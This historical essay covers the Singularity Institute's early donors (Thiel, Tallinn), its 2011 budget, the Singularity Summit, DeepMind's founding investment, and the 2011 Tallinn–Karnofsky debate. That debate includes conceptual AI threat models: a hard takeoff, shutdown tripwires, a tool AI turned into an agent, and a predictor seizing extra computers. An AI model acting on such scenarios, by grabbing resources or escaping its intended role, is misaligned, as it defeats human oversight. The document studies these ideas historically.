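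Thiel also saw acceleration as a way to make the future safer, so his enthusiasm for it does not show that he was indifferent to the risks. Bailey asked him about Bill Joy, the former chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, who had argued that humanity should give up AI, biotechnology and nanotechnology because they were too dangerous. Thiel replied that if virtuous people gave them up, evil people would develop them, and that only a totalitarian world state could enforce a ban everywhere. He thought free countries would probably develop the technologies more benignly, so he wanted them to move faster.

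But Thiel's reply deals with only one danger, that the wrong people will control the technology, such as the Chinese military or Islamic terrorist groups. Yudkowsky was more afraid that well-meaning programmers would give a superhuman machine the wrong goals, as he believed he had nearly done himself. Speed does not protect against that mistake and may make it more likely, since a team in a hurry has less time to check its design. Someone who shared Yudkowsky's fear would want the work on goals finished first, even if that delayed AGI, but the delay would worry anyone who shared Thiel's fear, because the wrong people might get there in the meantime.

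Bailey did not ask what Thiel would choose if the institute could make AI safer only by slowing its development. Judging by his statements, Thiel probably understood and partly shared the institute's concern with safety but worried more about progress being blocked, especially after 2008.

The ambiguity persisted after the institute changed its name. SMU's *Peter Thiel*, a biography for his appearance in Southern Methodist University's 2014–15 lecture season, still states that he "funds the artificial intelligence research of the Singularity Institute", probably because the wording came from an older text. "Artificial intelligence research" could mean either building AGI or learning how to make it safe.

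## What the donations paid for

In early 2011 the institute spent its money mainly on four salaries, a house for visiting researchers and an annual conference. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, wrote the fullest account of this spending. He interviewed Jasen Murray and others from the institute that February and published his notes at the end of April.

### The budget in 2011

The staff told Karnofsky that the institute spent around $500,000 a year. They also told him how much the four full-time employees were paid and how much the institute spent each month on visiting fellows, who lived and worked with it for a few months at a time. The table shows these figures as annual amounts.

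| Item | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, researcher | $80,000 |
| Michael Vassar, president | $60,000 |
| Amy Willey, chief operating officer | $50,000 |
| Anna Salamon, researcher | $36,000 |
| Visiting fellows, at $15,000 a month | $180,000 |
| Everything else (the remainder) | about $94,000 |
| Total | about $500,000 |

The amount for the fellows is probably too high, because the programme did not run all year. The early 2011 group was due to leave at the end of March, and the next programme, a "Rationality Bootcamp", began in June. Murray and two of the researchers, Peter de Blanc and Steve Rayhawk, received $1,500 a month plus room and board, while the other fellows got only room and board. Most of the $15,000 therefore went on housing and food.

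Salaries at the institute were modest. In *SIAI*, Brandon Reinhart compared Yudkowsky's salary with the pay of software developers and thought Yudkowsky could earn a fair amount more in private industry. The institute's 2009 tax return listed about $95,000 for Yudkowsky, but he explained that this included his pay for January 2010, which the payroll company had issued early.

By the staff's estimate of $500,000 to $700,000 for the past year's income, Thiel's $250,000 was between 36% and 50% of the total.

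The tax return for 2010 suggests that Thiel supplied between a quarter and a third of the money, not half. A gift of $250,000 is 27% of the $914,898 in total revenue that ProPublica lists for that year, and 33% of the contributions. The periods may not match exactly, since "the last year" in February 2011 could include a few weeks of 2011, but the staff had probably underestimated their income. Willey emailed Karnofsky after the interview that the institute had received $631,794 in 2009 and that the figure for 2010 would be higher.

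Spending in 2010 was $644,669, also higher than the staff had said. The conference may explain the difference. The staff described it as slightly profitable, so they may have left both its income and its costs out of their estimate. The return lists $158,891 of programme income, which came mostly or entirely from the conference. If the conference cost about as much as it earned, everything else cost about $486,000, close to the figure the staff gave Karnofsky.

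There is no sign that Thiel reserved his $250,000 for a particular purpose. Without it, the institute would have had to give up almost nothing in 2010. It ended the year with a surplus of $270,229, so it could have paid all its bills without him and still had about $20,000 left over. His gift mostly went into a reserve, which stood at about $440,000 at the end of the year. In 2011 contributions fell to $664,211 while spending rose by almost half, to $955,744. The institute nearly broke even because it earned more from its programmes, but expanding so fast would have been much riskier with only the $190,000 it would have had in the bank without Thiel's gift.

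Some of the earlier donations were embezzled. Willey, then an intern, discovered this in November 2009, according to Timelines. Two people who had worked for the institute had taken $118,803, almost a fifth of that year's receipts. The institute hired Willey as chief compliance officer the next month and gave its board members online access to the bank accounts. It won court judgments against both people in 2012, but by July of that year it had recovered only several thousand dollars.

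### The dispute over the interview

Murray ran the fellows programme, and some of the institute's supporters later argued that Karnofsky had interviewed the wrong person. They were writing on LessWrong, an online forum about rational thinking that Yudkowsky had started in 2009. One called it "a complete lie" to describe the conversation as an interview with the institute. This supporter wrote that Murray ran a student summer programme and knew nothing about the finances, that Karnofsky had chosen him without asking anyone, and that none of the institute's leaders had seen the notes before publication.

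Karnofsky replied that he had asked Vassar, the president, whom he should meet, and that Vassar had sent him to Murray. At least two other people were present, including one of the institute's donors. Murray reviewed the notes afterwards and asked Karnofsky to show them to Willey and Vassar, who both sent corrections. The defender thanked Karnofsky and admitted not having known any of this.

The published notes support Karnofsky's version. He named Willey among the commenters and added her figure for 2009 in the margin. He left the other figures unchanged because both sides had agreed to present them as rough estimates. The budget is therefore approximate, but the chief operating officer had a chance to correct it.

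The complaint is stronger when applied to the institute's plans. Karnofsky asked whether a lot more money would lead to a lot more work, and the staff answered that they had no immediate plans for more funding. They added that a team to build a Friendly AI might one day cost several million dollars a year. Six months later, the Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) listed uses for another $500,000 a year: hiring two more full-time researchers, running a two-week summer programme for gifted young mathematicians and programmers, and offering large prizes for solving research problems. Either the plans had developed quickly or the staff who spoke to Karnofsky had not known about them.

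### Essays, papers and visiting fellows

Yudkowsky was spending much of his time adapting the Sequences, a long series of online essays he had completed in April 2009, into two books about rationality. Under the 2011 plan, he would return to research on Friendly AI once the books were finished. Until then, donors who gave money for that research were paying its best-known researcher to work on the books.

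The institute saw this as a way to find donors and researchers, because readers who learned to follow an unfamiliar argument to its conclusion might accept the one about AI. There is some evidence that it worked. Many of the visiting fellows had discovered the institute through LessWrong, which had over 100,000 visitors a month by August 2011. Yudkowsky was also publishing *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long work of fan fiction, one chapter at a time. Several people who later gave large sums first heard of the institute through it.

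The more technical research began from a question the staff put to Karnofsky: how can one build something that keeps rewriting its own source code but never changes its overall goal? Part of the difficulty lies in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. A machine that can improve itself may replace any part that seems to make it do worse, including its method of choosing, so its designers need a method it would have no reason to replace.

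Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle, shows how a method can fail this test. A very good predictor offers you two boxes. The open box contains $1,000. The closed box contains $1,000,000 if the predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both. The predictor has already filled the boxes, so taking both always gets you $1,000 more than taking only the closed one. Causal decision theory, which counts only the effects of a choice, therefore recommends taking both.

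But suppose the predictor is right with probability *q*. People who take only the closed box then receive on average

*q* × $1,000,000,

and people who take both receive

(1 − *q*) × $1,000,000 + $1,000.

People who take one box do better on average whenever the predictor's accuracy, *q*, is above 0.5005. A machine that followed causal decision theory and expected to meet such predictors would have a reason to rewrite itself before they made their predictions. In "Timeless Decision Theory" (2010), Yudkowsky proposed that an agent should choose as if it were determining the output of its reasoning everywhere that reasoning takes place, including in the predictor's model of it. Such an agent takes one box and, in this case at least, has no reason to rewrite itself.

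De Blanc, one of the visiting fellows, studied AIs whose goals have no upper limit. In a 2009 paper he considered an agent that gives some probability to every hypothesis a computer could express. He proved, under certain assumptions, that if there is no limit to how good an outcome can be, the agent cannot calculate an expected value for any plan. This is because some very unlikely hypotheses involve rewards so large that the sum does not converge. Other papers from that year were less mathematical. Carl Shulman, for example, wrote about arms control and, with co-authors, about machine ethics for conferences on computing and philosophy.

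In 2008 the institute gave a grant to help start OpenCog, an open-source project to build AGI. Ben Goertzel, the institute's director of research, led the work, and Google funded eleven interns to join it that summer. The institute lost interest in OpenCog after Tyler Emerson left in early 2009, and Goertzel gave up his post in 2010. That October he published an essay explaining why he did not believe what he called the institute's "Scary Idea". A donor who wanted AGI built was therefore getting some of what they wanted in 2008, but very little of it by 2011.

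Other plans had nothing to do with AI. Vassar wanted to set up a "Persistent Problems Group", a panel of well-known experts who would make sense of the research on practical subjects such as nutrition. Murray understood that the group would also employ young scientists to do experiments without having to teach or apply for grants. The staff hoped it would show that they were generally competent and so give people a reason to trust them about AI. Some LessWrong readers were unconvinced, and one pointed out that scientists already write surveys of research in their fields. The group still needed funding and might not have become part of the institute, so donors to the institute probably paid for little more than Vassar's time. He left in 2012 to found MetaMed, a company that gave personalised medical advice.

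Karnofsky agreed that superhuman AI could be extremely dangerous, but he could not tell whether the institute's staff were the right people to address the danger. He saw no patents or successful products, and the publications were in philosophy, which he thought might not be relevant. He suggested that the staff use their insights to make something harmless, such as speech recognition or translation software, which would earn money and show that they were as capable as they believed. The staff answered that publishing knowledge useful for building AGI could be dangerous, because somebody else might use it to build an unfriendly AGI first.

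If the staff were right about the danger, they had a good reason for secrecy. But a group with no special insight could have given the same reason, so it did not help donors judge whether the staff had any. Karnofsky decided to look for evidence elsewhere, starting with a conversation with Jaan Tallinn.

### The Singularity Summit

The institute held its Singularity Summit every year from 2006 to 2012 and then sold it. The first took place at Stanford University in May 2006, and later ones were held in San Francisco, San Jose and New York. By 2011 the Summit was attracting about 1,000 people and regular coverage in the national press.

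The speakers did not all share the institute's views. The first programme included Thiel, Yudkowsky and Ray Kurzweil, but also the environmentalist Bill McKibben, who had written against enhancing humans. Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, and the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks spoke in 2007. Later speakers included the philosopher David Chalmers, the magician James Randi and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. Thiel and Tallinn spoke in 2011. Karnofsky told the staff that many impressive people were loosely connected with the institute in this way, but few had explicitly endorsed its mission.

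A ticket for the second Summit cost $50 and included two lunches and a reception. In *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA*, Emerson explained that the institute had kept the price low to attract a large audience, and that tickets to such an event would normally cost hundreds of dollars. (The invitation contradicts Reinhart's belief that the Summit was free until 2008.) The 2007 event cost $101,577. Even 1,000 tickets would have covered only about half of that, so donors or sponsors had to pay the rest.

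The Summit later began to pay for itself. It brought in $194,686 in 2009 and, according to Reinhart, made its first surplus in 2010. The institute's programme income reached $282,134 in 2011, about 30% of its revenue, though this may include fees for its rationality camps. Most of the money went back into running the events. Reinhart argued that a conference that covers its costs gives a charity free publicity. This does not count staff time, and Willey had to produce the Summits while also running the institute's operations.

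The Summit's main benefit was the people it brought together. In its 2011 plan, the Singularity Institute called itself "a networking center for scientists, entrepreneurs, and investors". It said that several former speakers, including Chalmers and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, had gone on to do important work on its subject. The Summit also interested people who had doubts about the institute. In a 2010 GiveWell post, Karnofsky wrote that he did not consider the institute a strong opportunity for donors, but would attend that year's Summit to learn more.

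### How the founders of DeepMind met Thiel

That Summit took place in San Francisco on 14 and 15 August 2010. Two of the speakers, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, had come to meet Thiel. Hassabis was a British neuroscientist who had designed computer games, and Legg was the AI researcher who had criticised Yudkowsky's caution in 2008. They wanted to start a company that would build AGI. Most investors then thought the idea absurd, but Thiel already supported an organisation that took it seriously.

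Yudkowsky introduced the two men to Thiel at a party Thiel held at his San Francisco house. Hassabis, a former chess prodigy, knew that Thiel was a strong player. By his own later account, he talked about chess instead of asking for money. He suggested that the game is so good because the bishop and the knight are worth about the same but move in completely different ways. Thiel was intrigued and invited them back the next day to explain their plans. He then invested $2.25 million in what became DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014.

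The investment was nine times the $250,000 that Thiel had given the institute over the previous year, and about three and a half times what the institute spent in 2010. It was also larger than all the Thiel Foundation's gifts to the institute combined, which Inside Philanthropy's *Thiel Foundation* puts at $1.627 million.

Thiel received DeepMind shares for his $2.25 million and could profit if a market for AGI eventually developed, whereas he would never get back his donations to the institute. The comparison therefore does not prove that he cared more about building AGI than about making it safe.

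The introduction cost the institute almost nothing and does not appear in its accounts, but it may have affected the development of AI more than anything in the 2010 budget. It is also hard to reconcile with what the staff told Karnofsky six months later, that they would not publish knowledge that might help others build AGI. One of the institute's founders had already helped two people who wanted to build AGI find the money. As a sign that outsiders valued their community, the staff even mentioned to Karnofsky that Google had hired a friend of theirs to work on AGI.

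Any conference on AGI in 2010 was likely to attract both people who feared it and people who wanted to build it, partly because so few people took it seriously. To persuade people that AGI could be dangerous, the institute first had to persuade them that it was possible and would be enormously powerful. Anyone who accepted this also had a reason to build AGI, or to invest in a company that would.

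Whether the introduction did harm depends on what would have happened without it. If somebody was going to start a well-funded AGI company anyway, the institute had reason to prefer founders who knew its arguments, and Legg had been discussing those arguments with Yudkowsky for years. If Hassabis and Legg would have struggled to find another investor, then by Yudkowsky's reasoning the introduction made the world more dangerous, because it brought AGI closer while the institute's own work on safe goals had barely begun.

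## How Jaan Tallinn became a donor

When Karnofsky interviewed the institute's staff in February 2011, he knew that Peter Thiel supported it but not that Jaan Tallinn did. By then, Tallinn had been a donor for about two years. He had found one of Yudkowsky's essays online, spent most of a year reading the others, and written to Yudkowsky.

### From Skype to the first cheque

Tallinn studied physics at the University of Tartu in Estonia and made computer games for about ten years before he turned to internet software. He was one of seven people who received founding shares in Skype, and he sold them when eBay bought the company in September 2005.

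According to *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?*, a 2018 Popular Science profile, Tallinn was looking for something new to do when he came across the essay "Staring into the Singularity" in 2007 and was hooked. The essay runs through the history of life and civilisation, from the first self-copying molecule to the invention of the computer, and predicts that it will all end in less than thirty years.

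Yudkowsky wrote the essay before he changed his mind about superintelligence, so Tallinn is unlikely to have learned about the danger from it. Yudkowsky argued for that danger in later writings, mainly the blog posts he was then publishing.

Yudkowsky had written more than a thousand articles and posts, and they were awkward to read. Many were on Overcoming Bias, a blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson, so the two men's posts were mixed together. In an April 2026 interview on the Manifold podcast, *AI Billionaire on Existential Risk*, Tallinn said he wrote a program that collected Yudkowsky's posts and put them in chronological order. It also added a note to each link to show whether it was worth clicking, and cut off the comments after Yudkowsky's last reply. Tallinn read the results on his iPhone.

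He then sent Yudkowsky an email, entirely in lower case, introducing himself as "one of the founding engineers of skype". He agreed that preparing for an AI more intelligent than humans was "one of the top tasks for humanity" and wanted to help.

Soon afterwards Tallinn flew to the San Francisco Bay Area for other meetings and met Yudkowsky at a Panera Bread café in Millbrae, where they talked for four hours. Tallinn recalled in *Pausing the AI Revolution?*, a 2023 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that he had looked for flaws in Yudkowsky's arguments and found none. Yudkowsky remembered him as one of the very few people who understood the details. After the meeting Tallinn wrote the institute a cheque for $5,000.

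This was a small gift from someone who had sold founding shares in Skype. It would have covered less than a month of Yudkowsky's 2011 salary, and it was a twentieth of the limit on Thiel's first donation match.

### Checking the dates

Tallinn has told the story himself several times, including in a 2015 interview with the website Edge. His accounts support the magazine's on the main events, but they differ about when he started reading.

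| Account | Started reading Yudkowsky | Met Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| Edge, 2015 | During a lawsuit over Skype in 2009 | 2009 |
| Popular Science, 2018 | 2007 | About 2009 |
| The Cognitive Revolution, 2023 | At the end of his time at Skype | About spring 2009 |
| Manifold, 2026 | 2007 or 2008, while still at Skype | 2009 |

The date of the meeting is fairly certain, but it is less certain when Tallinn started reading, and the 2015 account probably puts that too late. The lawsuit was between Skype's main founders and the investors who had bought most of the company from eBay. Tallinn was on the opposite side from his employer, which kept him from his normal work for about half a year and would have given him time to read. But if he met Yudkowsky in spring 2009 after reading for most of a year, he must have started by the middle of 2008.

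A start in late 2007 or early 2008 fits the other three accounts and would also explain a small disagreement about the email. In the magazine's version, Tallinn wrote it after finishing the last of the essays, but he told Manifold that he wrote because Yudkowsky could write faster than Tallinn could read. Tallinn's version is more plausible because Yudkowsky was still adding to the Sequences until April 2009.

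Tallinn told Edge that he had "eased out gradually" from Skype, though the profile gives the impression that he had left after the sale. Tartu Ülikooli Sihtasutus' *Jaan Tallinn* (2012), a CV on the University of Tartu foundation's website, lists his job at Skype as current in May 2012, along with a partnership since 2005 in the investment firm Ambient Sound Investments. He was therefore still working as an engineer and investor when he took up Yudkowsky's ideas.

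### The search for a rebuttal

When Karnofsky complained about the lack of endorsements, the institute's staff told him that Tallinn had spent several days going around the Bay Area looking for a good intellectual rebuttal to their ideas and had found none.

The staff had an interest in telling this story. When Tallinn explained in 2015, 2023 and 2026 how he became involved, he mentioned only his reading and his meeting with Yudkowsky, not the tour. It is also unclear whether the tour came before or after the first cheque.

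Even if it happened just as the staff described, its value as evidence depends on how likely Tallinn was to find a good rebuttal if one existed. Let *r* be the probability, before the search, that there is a good rebuttal, and let *m* be the probability that the search would miss it. After an unsuccessful search, the probability that a good rebuttal exists is

*r* × *m* / (*r* × *m* + 1 − *r*).

If *r* is one half and the search had a 20% chance of missing a rebuttal, finding none would lower the probability that one exists to about 17%. If the search had a 90% chance of missing one, the probability would fall only to about 47%, so Tallinn would have learned almost nothing.

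There are reasons to think *m* was high. Karnofsky told the staff that he had seen few decisive answers to their arguments, but that the people best placed to give such answers might be ignoring the institute. An expert who has never thought seriously about an argument is unlikely to give the best reply to it in one conversation. Tallinn also had to judge the replies, perhaps after a year of reading mostly one side.

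Tallinn had not heard every serious objection. He and Karnofsky discussed the institute by telephone and email in May and June 2011, and GiveWell published the exchange (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011). On 12 May Karnofsky described an AI that would be very good at predicting the results of different actions but would only report its predictions. Tallinn thanked him for "a scenario that i hadn't even considered". He had an answer the next day and did not change his mind about the danger, but the objection was obvious enough that a thorough search should have turned it up.

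The search is some evidence for the argument, because several days of conversations in the Bay Area would probably have exposed a simple mistake that any good programmer could see.

But Karnofsky mainly doubted the institute's team and approach, and a search for rebuttals to its ideas could not settle that doubt. In the phone call two days before the email about predictions, Tallinn said he knew little about the institute's research. He thought its most important contribution by far was pointing out the problem of Friendly AI, because it was the first group to bring it to his attention. His support was therefore better evidence that the danger was real than that the institute could do anything about it.

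### The match with Edwin Evans

By the end of 2010 Tallinn was supporting the institute publicly. He and Edwin Evans, chief executive of the mobile software company Quinly, offered to match all donations made by 20 January 2011, up to a total of $125,000. The institute described Evans as a long-time donor and Tallinn as a more recent one.

If other donors gave enough to use up the match, the campaign raised at least $250,000, as much as Thiel had given over the previous year. The announcement did not specify how the two backers would divide the cost. An equal split would have made Tallinn's share up to $62,500, more than twelve times his first gift.

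The appeal addressed people who wanted their donations to do the most good per dollar. Tallinn reasoned similarly. He told Edge in 2015 that he was a "convinced consequentialist", someone who judges actions by their results, and that he looked for areas where his contribution would make the most difference. He thought inequality and global warming were important but did not expect to have much effect on them. Threats to human survival had received so little attention that he could help at once, at first by lending his reputation to the arguments.

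The announcement also included a statement from Tallinn. He wrote that humans had become the dominant species because they were the most intelligent, and that in this century they would hand that position to machines, which would then steer history. He concluded that the institute's work was enormously important because "we have only one shot at getting the transition right".

Some arithmetic shows why the number of attempts matters. Suppose each attempt has a probability *s* of going well. If people could recover from their failures and try up to *n* times, the probability of eventual success would be

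1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ.

With *s* at 30% and ten attempts, the chance of success is about 97%. Research that raised *s* to 40% would increase this to just over 99%, a gain of about two percentage points. The same research is worth much more when nobody can learn from a failure and try again, because it raises the chance of success on a single attempt from 30% to 40%.

Whether there is only one attempt depends on how quickly machines overtake people. If it happened slowly, people might notice and correct mistakes, as they do with most technologies. In his statement, Tallinn assumed that they could not. He also assumed that the institute's research would improve the odds, which does not follow from the size of the danger.

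Tallinn added that he had found no organisation on his side of the planet that took the problem as seriously, so the institute was "worth following" from ten time zones away. The Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford University research centre that studied threats to human survival, already existed and was only two time zones from Estonia. He may have excluded it because it worked on a wide range of threats and had no plan to build a Friendly AI.

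The copy of the announcement in MIRI's web archive differs slightly from what donors read in 2010. It uses the institute's later name, even in Tallinn's praise for "MIRI's work". A former visiting fellow reposted the announcement on LessWrong during the campaign, and that version has "SIAI", the initials of the old name. Somebody at the institute probably replaced the name throughout its old pages. The change does not affect Tallinn's argument, but it could mislead readers about which organisation he was endorsing. In 2010 the institute was still running the Singularity Summit, and in the appeal it listed that year's event, which over 600 people attended, among its achievements.

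### Two routes to the same institute

Tallinn became a donor to the institute after months of reading. He had accepted an argument that AI could end human control of the future, and he wanted to help the people who had made it. Thiel, by contrast, became involved through a dinner and his interest in technology that other funders neglected, and the institute was one of several such causes he supported.

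Thiel and Tallinn both considered AI a possible cause of catastrophe, and both wanted to work on something that others neglected. But if someone had convinced Tallinn that AI wasn't dangerous, he would have lost his main reason for giving, whereas Thiel could still have supported the institute as an unusual group working on a technology he wanted to see.

The two men also invested in some of the same companies, including Demis Hassabis's DeepMind. Tallinn told The Cognitive Revolution that he had walked up to Hassabis at a conference, and he told Manifold that this was in about 2011. He later invested and eventually joined the board. He did not want to speed the company up, so he tried to own "just enough to have a voice". He said in Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups* (2023) that he also invested so that his money would take the place of "money that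 doesn't care".

Tallinn invested in DeepMind because he was already worried about what it might build. Kahn (2020), a journalist at Fortune, wrote in *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity* that the investment first made Tallinn worry about AI. That cannot be right, because Tallinn met Yudkowsky in 2009, before DeepMind existed.

Tallinn also co-founded MetaMed, Michael Vassar's medical company, and Thiel invested $500,000 in it. It had closed by April 2015 because, according to Tallinn, it had never handled enough cases to learn from them.

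## Tallinn's case for the institute and GiveWell's objections

Jaan Tallinn and Holden Karnofsky spoke by telephone on 10 May 2011 and continued the discussion by email until 24 June. Dario Amodei, a physicist who co-founded the AI company Anthropic ten years later, joined the call. *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011) contains the transcript and emails, and is the fullest record of what a large donor thought the institute's money was for.

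### What Tallinn wanted from the institute

Tallinn put the probability "of us dying from an AGI disaster" in double digits. In a later email he gave at least a 10% chance that somebody would build AGI within two decades, or by 2031. Karnofsky replied that this did not sound unreasonable. They disagreed much more about what a charity could usefully do beforehand.

Tallinn compared humanity to a patient with a terminal disease, who looks for a cure even if the search has little chance of success because the alternative is to sit and wait. He thought 2011 might be too early to build safety tools, but that doing nothing would be much worse. As in his appeal to donors a few months earlier, he pointed to what human intelligence had already done to the planet. He could not imagine that machines as far above humans as humans are above insects would leave the world as it was.

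Tallinn was most afraid of a hard takeoff, in which machine intelligence rises from roughly human to far superhuman too fast for people to react. According to Karnofsky's notes, Tallinn said by phone that it was very important to prevent one if possible. Tallinn's edited version said only that every form of hard takeoff is dangerous because people could neither steer nor reverse it. He explained that he had wanted to be more precise, but the change matters because someone who wants to prevent a hard takeoff might try to slow AI down, whereas the institute hoped to make the machine safe before it took off.

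Tallinn knew little about the institute's research. He valued it mainly for pointing out the problem of Friendly AI, which the AI developers he had talked to were often unaware of. He quoted Moshe Looks, the lead AGI developer at Google, who had told a conference in Oxford that AI developers should listen to Yudkowsky "even if it's annoying to admit that he's right".

When Karnofsky asked whether the institute should raise awareness or develop tools, Tallinn answered that tools were clearly more valuable. He wanted "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut an AGI down if it behaved in ways its makers did not expect. He also mentioned the institute's work on decision theory.

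Tallinn thought the institute had enough money for its current work, and that it should consider how it could use more to expand the search for answers. His case for new donations therefore depended on tools that the institute had mostly not begun to build. One reader of the LessWrong post *GiveWell interview with major SIAI donor Jaan Tallinn* (2011) objected that if specialised AI could soon do the research better, 99% of the institute's value lay in identifying the problem, which it had already done.

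### Competence, timing and the bomb

Karnofsky told Tallinn that he was still struggling to evaluate the institute's team, which had few technical credentials. Tallinn, who had programmed computers for most of his life, vouched that its members were very intelligent and immersed in the right problems. He knew of only two to five research groups in the world that took safety seriously, and wanted many more.

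Karnofsky also suggested again that the institute prove itself by making something useful, such as translation software. Tallinn replied that this was like requiring a cure for a terminal disease to have another use. His reply explains why products were not the goal, but Karnofsky mainly wanted them as a test of the institute's ability, and success at an easier task would still have been some evidence of that.

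Karnofsky argued that even a competent team might be working too early, and compared its task to designing Facebook before the internet, or even the computer, existed. He expected people working with computers to surpass unaided humans in every field, including the study of intelligence, before computers did so alone. By the time anyone could build AGI, researchers would have much better tools for thinking about it and could quickly redo everything the institute had done. For example, a specialised "philosopher AI" might work out a theory of Friendly AI on its own.

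Tallinn accepted that this could happen but wanted a plausible account of how. Without one, he wrote, one might as well assume that an asteroid would hit the earth that afternoon. In his experience, developers of specialised AI rarely thought about safety, and those who did had often got the idea from the institute.

The strength of Karnofsky's argument depends on how long the better tools exist before AGI does. If the tools came ten years earlier, researchers could start again and lose little, but if both came in the same month, researchers would have only the work already done. Work such as training researchers and persuading developers is also harder to postpone, because people need time to learn and to change their minds.

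Amodei had a more basic objection to Tallinn's comparison of the institute's work to defusing a bomb, which he said assumed too much knowledge of the situation. There might be no bomb, or it might look very different from what anyone expected, and the actions that seemed likely to defuse it might set it off. He thought the leading possibility was that the concepts of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI would not apply to what happened. Karnofsky made a milder argument, that people who know nothing about bombs cannot help the bomb squad by thinking up ideas before it arrives and should spend their energy on other important problems.

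Amodei's version is harder to answer by pointing to the size of the danger. Suppose a project has a probability *p* of preventing a catastrophe and a probability *q* of causing one that would not otherwise have happened. If avoiding the catastrophe is worth *V*, the expected benefit of the project is

(*p* − *q*) × *V*.

A larger *V* makes a good project better and a bad one worse, but cannot make a bad project good. Tallinn replied that the burden of proof lay with those who said the institute's work could not be useful, and that "we should be doing everything we can". This answers the objection that the research was useless, where *q* is zero, but not the objection that it might do harm. Nine months before the call, the institute had introduced the founders of DeepMind to Thiel, which by the institute's own reasoning might have been harmful.

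### The Google Maps AGI

Much of the correspondence was about tool AI, which Tallinn had admitted he hadn't considered. A tool AI calculates and reports answers but takes no actions of its own. Karnofsky called his version the "Google Maps AGI". Google Maps compares routes and displays the best one, and the user can ask for another, but the program doesn't drive the car.

He wrote out the program in a few lines of code. It would turn the user's request into a function *U* that scores outcomes. A second function, *f*, would predict the outcome of each action *a* from a fixed set of data, *D*. The program would then find the action with the highest value of

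*U*(*f*(*a*, *D*))

and show it to the user, together with its likely consequences. An agent could make exactly the same calculation, but its last instruction would be to carry out the action.

Karnofsky expected the prediction function to come from an understanding of how humans make predictions. Programmers would then run the same methods on better hardware. He compared this to arithmetic, where computers surpassed people almost overnight once programmers had written the instructions, and the computers never rewrote their own code. He argued that an AGI could arrive just as suddenly and still only print its results.

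Tallinn mainly replied that such a machine would be unstable, because anyone could write a trivial "master program" that asked it for the best next step towards some goal, carried out the step and asked again. His example was a program that kept asking what data to send over the internet to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere. Karnofsky at first answered that connecting Google Maps to a car was neither easy nor tempting for a reasonable person. He later conceded that turning his machine into an agent would "probably though not definitely" be trivial, but he thought an agent that could only send data might achieve less than a well-funded human.

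Karnofsky and Tallinn both considered the machine extremely dangerous. Karnofsky worried that its owner would use it to design weapons and take over the world. He saw this as a reason to doubt the institute's work, because a greedy owner would ignore any theory of Friendly AI, and a well-meaning owner who accepted oversight from other people would be safe without one. Tallinn thought a well-meaning owner might still destroy the world through a bug or an ambiguous question. He also hoped that the institute's work would make it more likely that careful people built the machine, or that somebody built a Friendly AI first.

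They also disagreed about whether the machine would improve itself. Tallinn thought its developers would soon ask it for better code, because software teams are always short of good programmers. Karnofsky expected them to ask for medicines or weapons first. He also doubted that the machine could easily improve on human prediction, which had evolved through millions of years of trial and error. Tallinn answered that human thought was a recent product of evolution, built from unsuitable materials and selected for the survival of genes rather than for accuracy. In the end, Karnofsky gave each outcome a substantial probability.

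Tallinn still worried about the prediction function itself. He asked what the machine would do with a question such as an unsolved problem in mathematics, and what would stop it from seizing more computers to find the answer. Karnofsky did not see the risk. He wrote that people can imagine the results of an action without performing it, and that a computer working through a formula need not interfere with anything.

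Karnofsky's answer holds if the function is a fixed formula. Tallinn suspected that most of the difficulty lay in the prediction itself, because predicting a world full of intelligent beings might require a machine that plans its own research. A reader of the LessWrong post argued that a report is also an action with consequences, so a machine that chose among possible reports by predicting their effects would already be an agent. Karnofsky's program avoids this problem only if it chooses its wording by some other rule.

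### "Too many ANDs"

On 24 June Tallinn tried to state Karnofsky's position in a form they could test. As he understood it, Karnofsky was at least 99% confident that, barring some other disaster, the first AGI would be a Google Maps AGI, it would have no harmful side effects, and nobody would use it to create another kind of AGI. Tallinn put the probability of all three being true at less than 10% because the claim contained "too many ANDs", and probably less than 1% after considering other evidence.

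Each "and" lowers the probability unless the added step is certain to follow from the others. If three steps are independent and each is 80% likely, the chance that all three happen is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512,

or about 51%. To be 99% confident of the whole scenario, one would need to be about 99.7% confident of each step.

But the number of steps alone does not explain Tallinn's own figure. Three equally likely, independent steps have a combined chance below 10% only if each is less than about 46% likely, so he must have thought that some of the steps were individually improbable.

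The steps are not independent either. Developers careful enough to build a machine that only reports are also more likely to check it for side effects and to keep other people from turning it into an agent, so the steps tend to succeed or fail together. Success at one step could also make another less likely, since the more useful the machine is, the more people will want to let it act. With three steps at 80% each, the chance that all three succeed ranges from 40%, if no two ever fail together, to 80%, if they always fail together.

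Karnofsky answered that this was not exactly his position. He thought it most likely that specialised AI would make the institute's work obsolete before anyone built AGI. He also saw a strong possibility that the whole discussion would look silly in 50 years for reasons nobody could foresee. He gave most of the remaining probability, which was relatively small, to the Google Maps AGI. He therefore thought that showing it was unlikely would do little to show that the institute was useful.

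He added that one can restate any prediction as a long series of "ands", and that he saw the institute's scenario that way. For the institute's theory to matter, AGI would have to arrive before better research tools did and take the form of an agent, its builders would have to know the theory and use it, and the theory would have to be right. If five independent steps each have an 80% chance, the chance of all five is only 33%.

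The heuristic therefore counts against both scenarios, which leaves a disagreement about the burden of proof. Tallinn thought that with human survival at stake, a modest chance of being useful justified the work, so a critic had to show that it was almost certainly useless. Karnofsky was advising donors who could give to other charities, and wanted evidence that this one would do more good.

### Karnofsky's critique of 2012

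Eleven months later, Karnofsky published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* on LessWrong (Karnofsky, 2012). He explained why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the institute, and thanked Amodei, among others, for comments on a draft. In 2011 he had mostly argued that the institute's work would turn out to be irrelevant. He now added that if the work affected the risk of human extinction at all, it would increase that risk.

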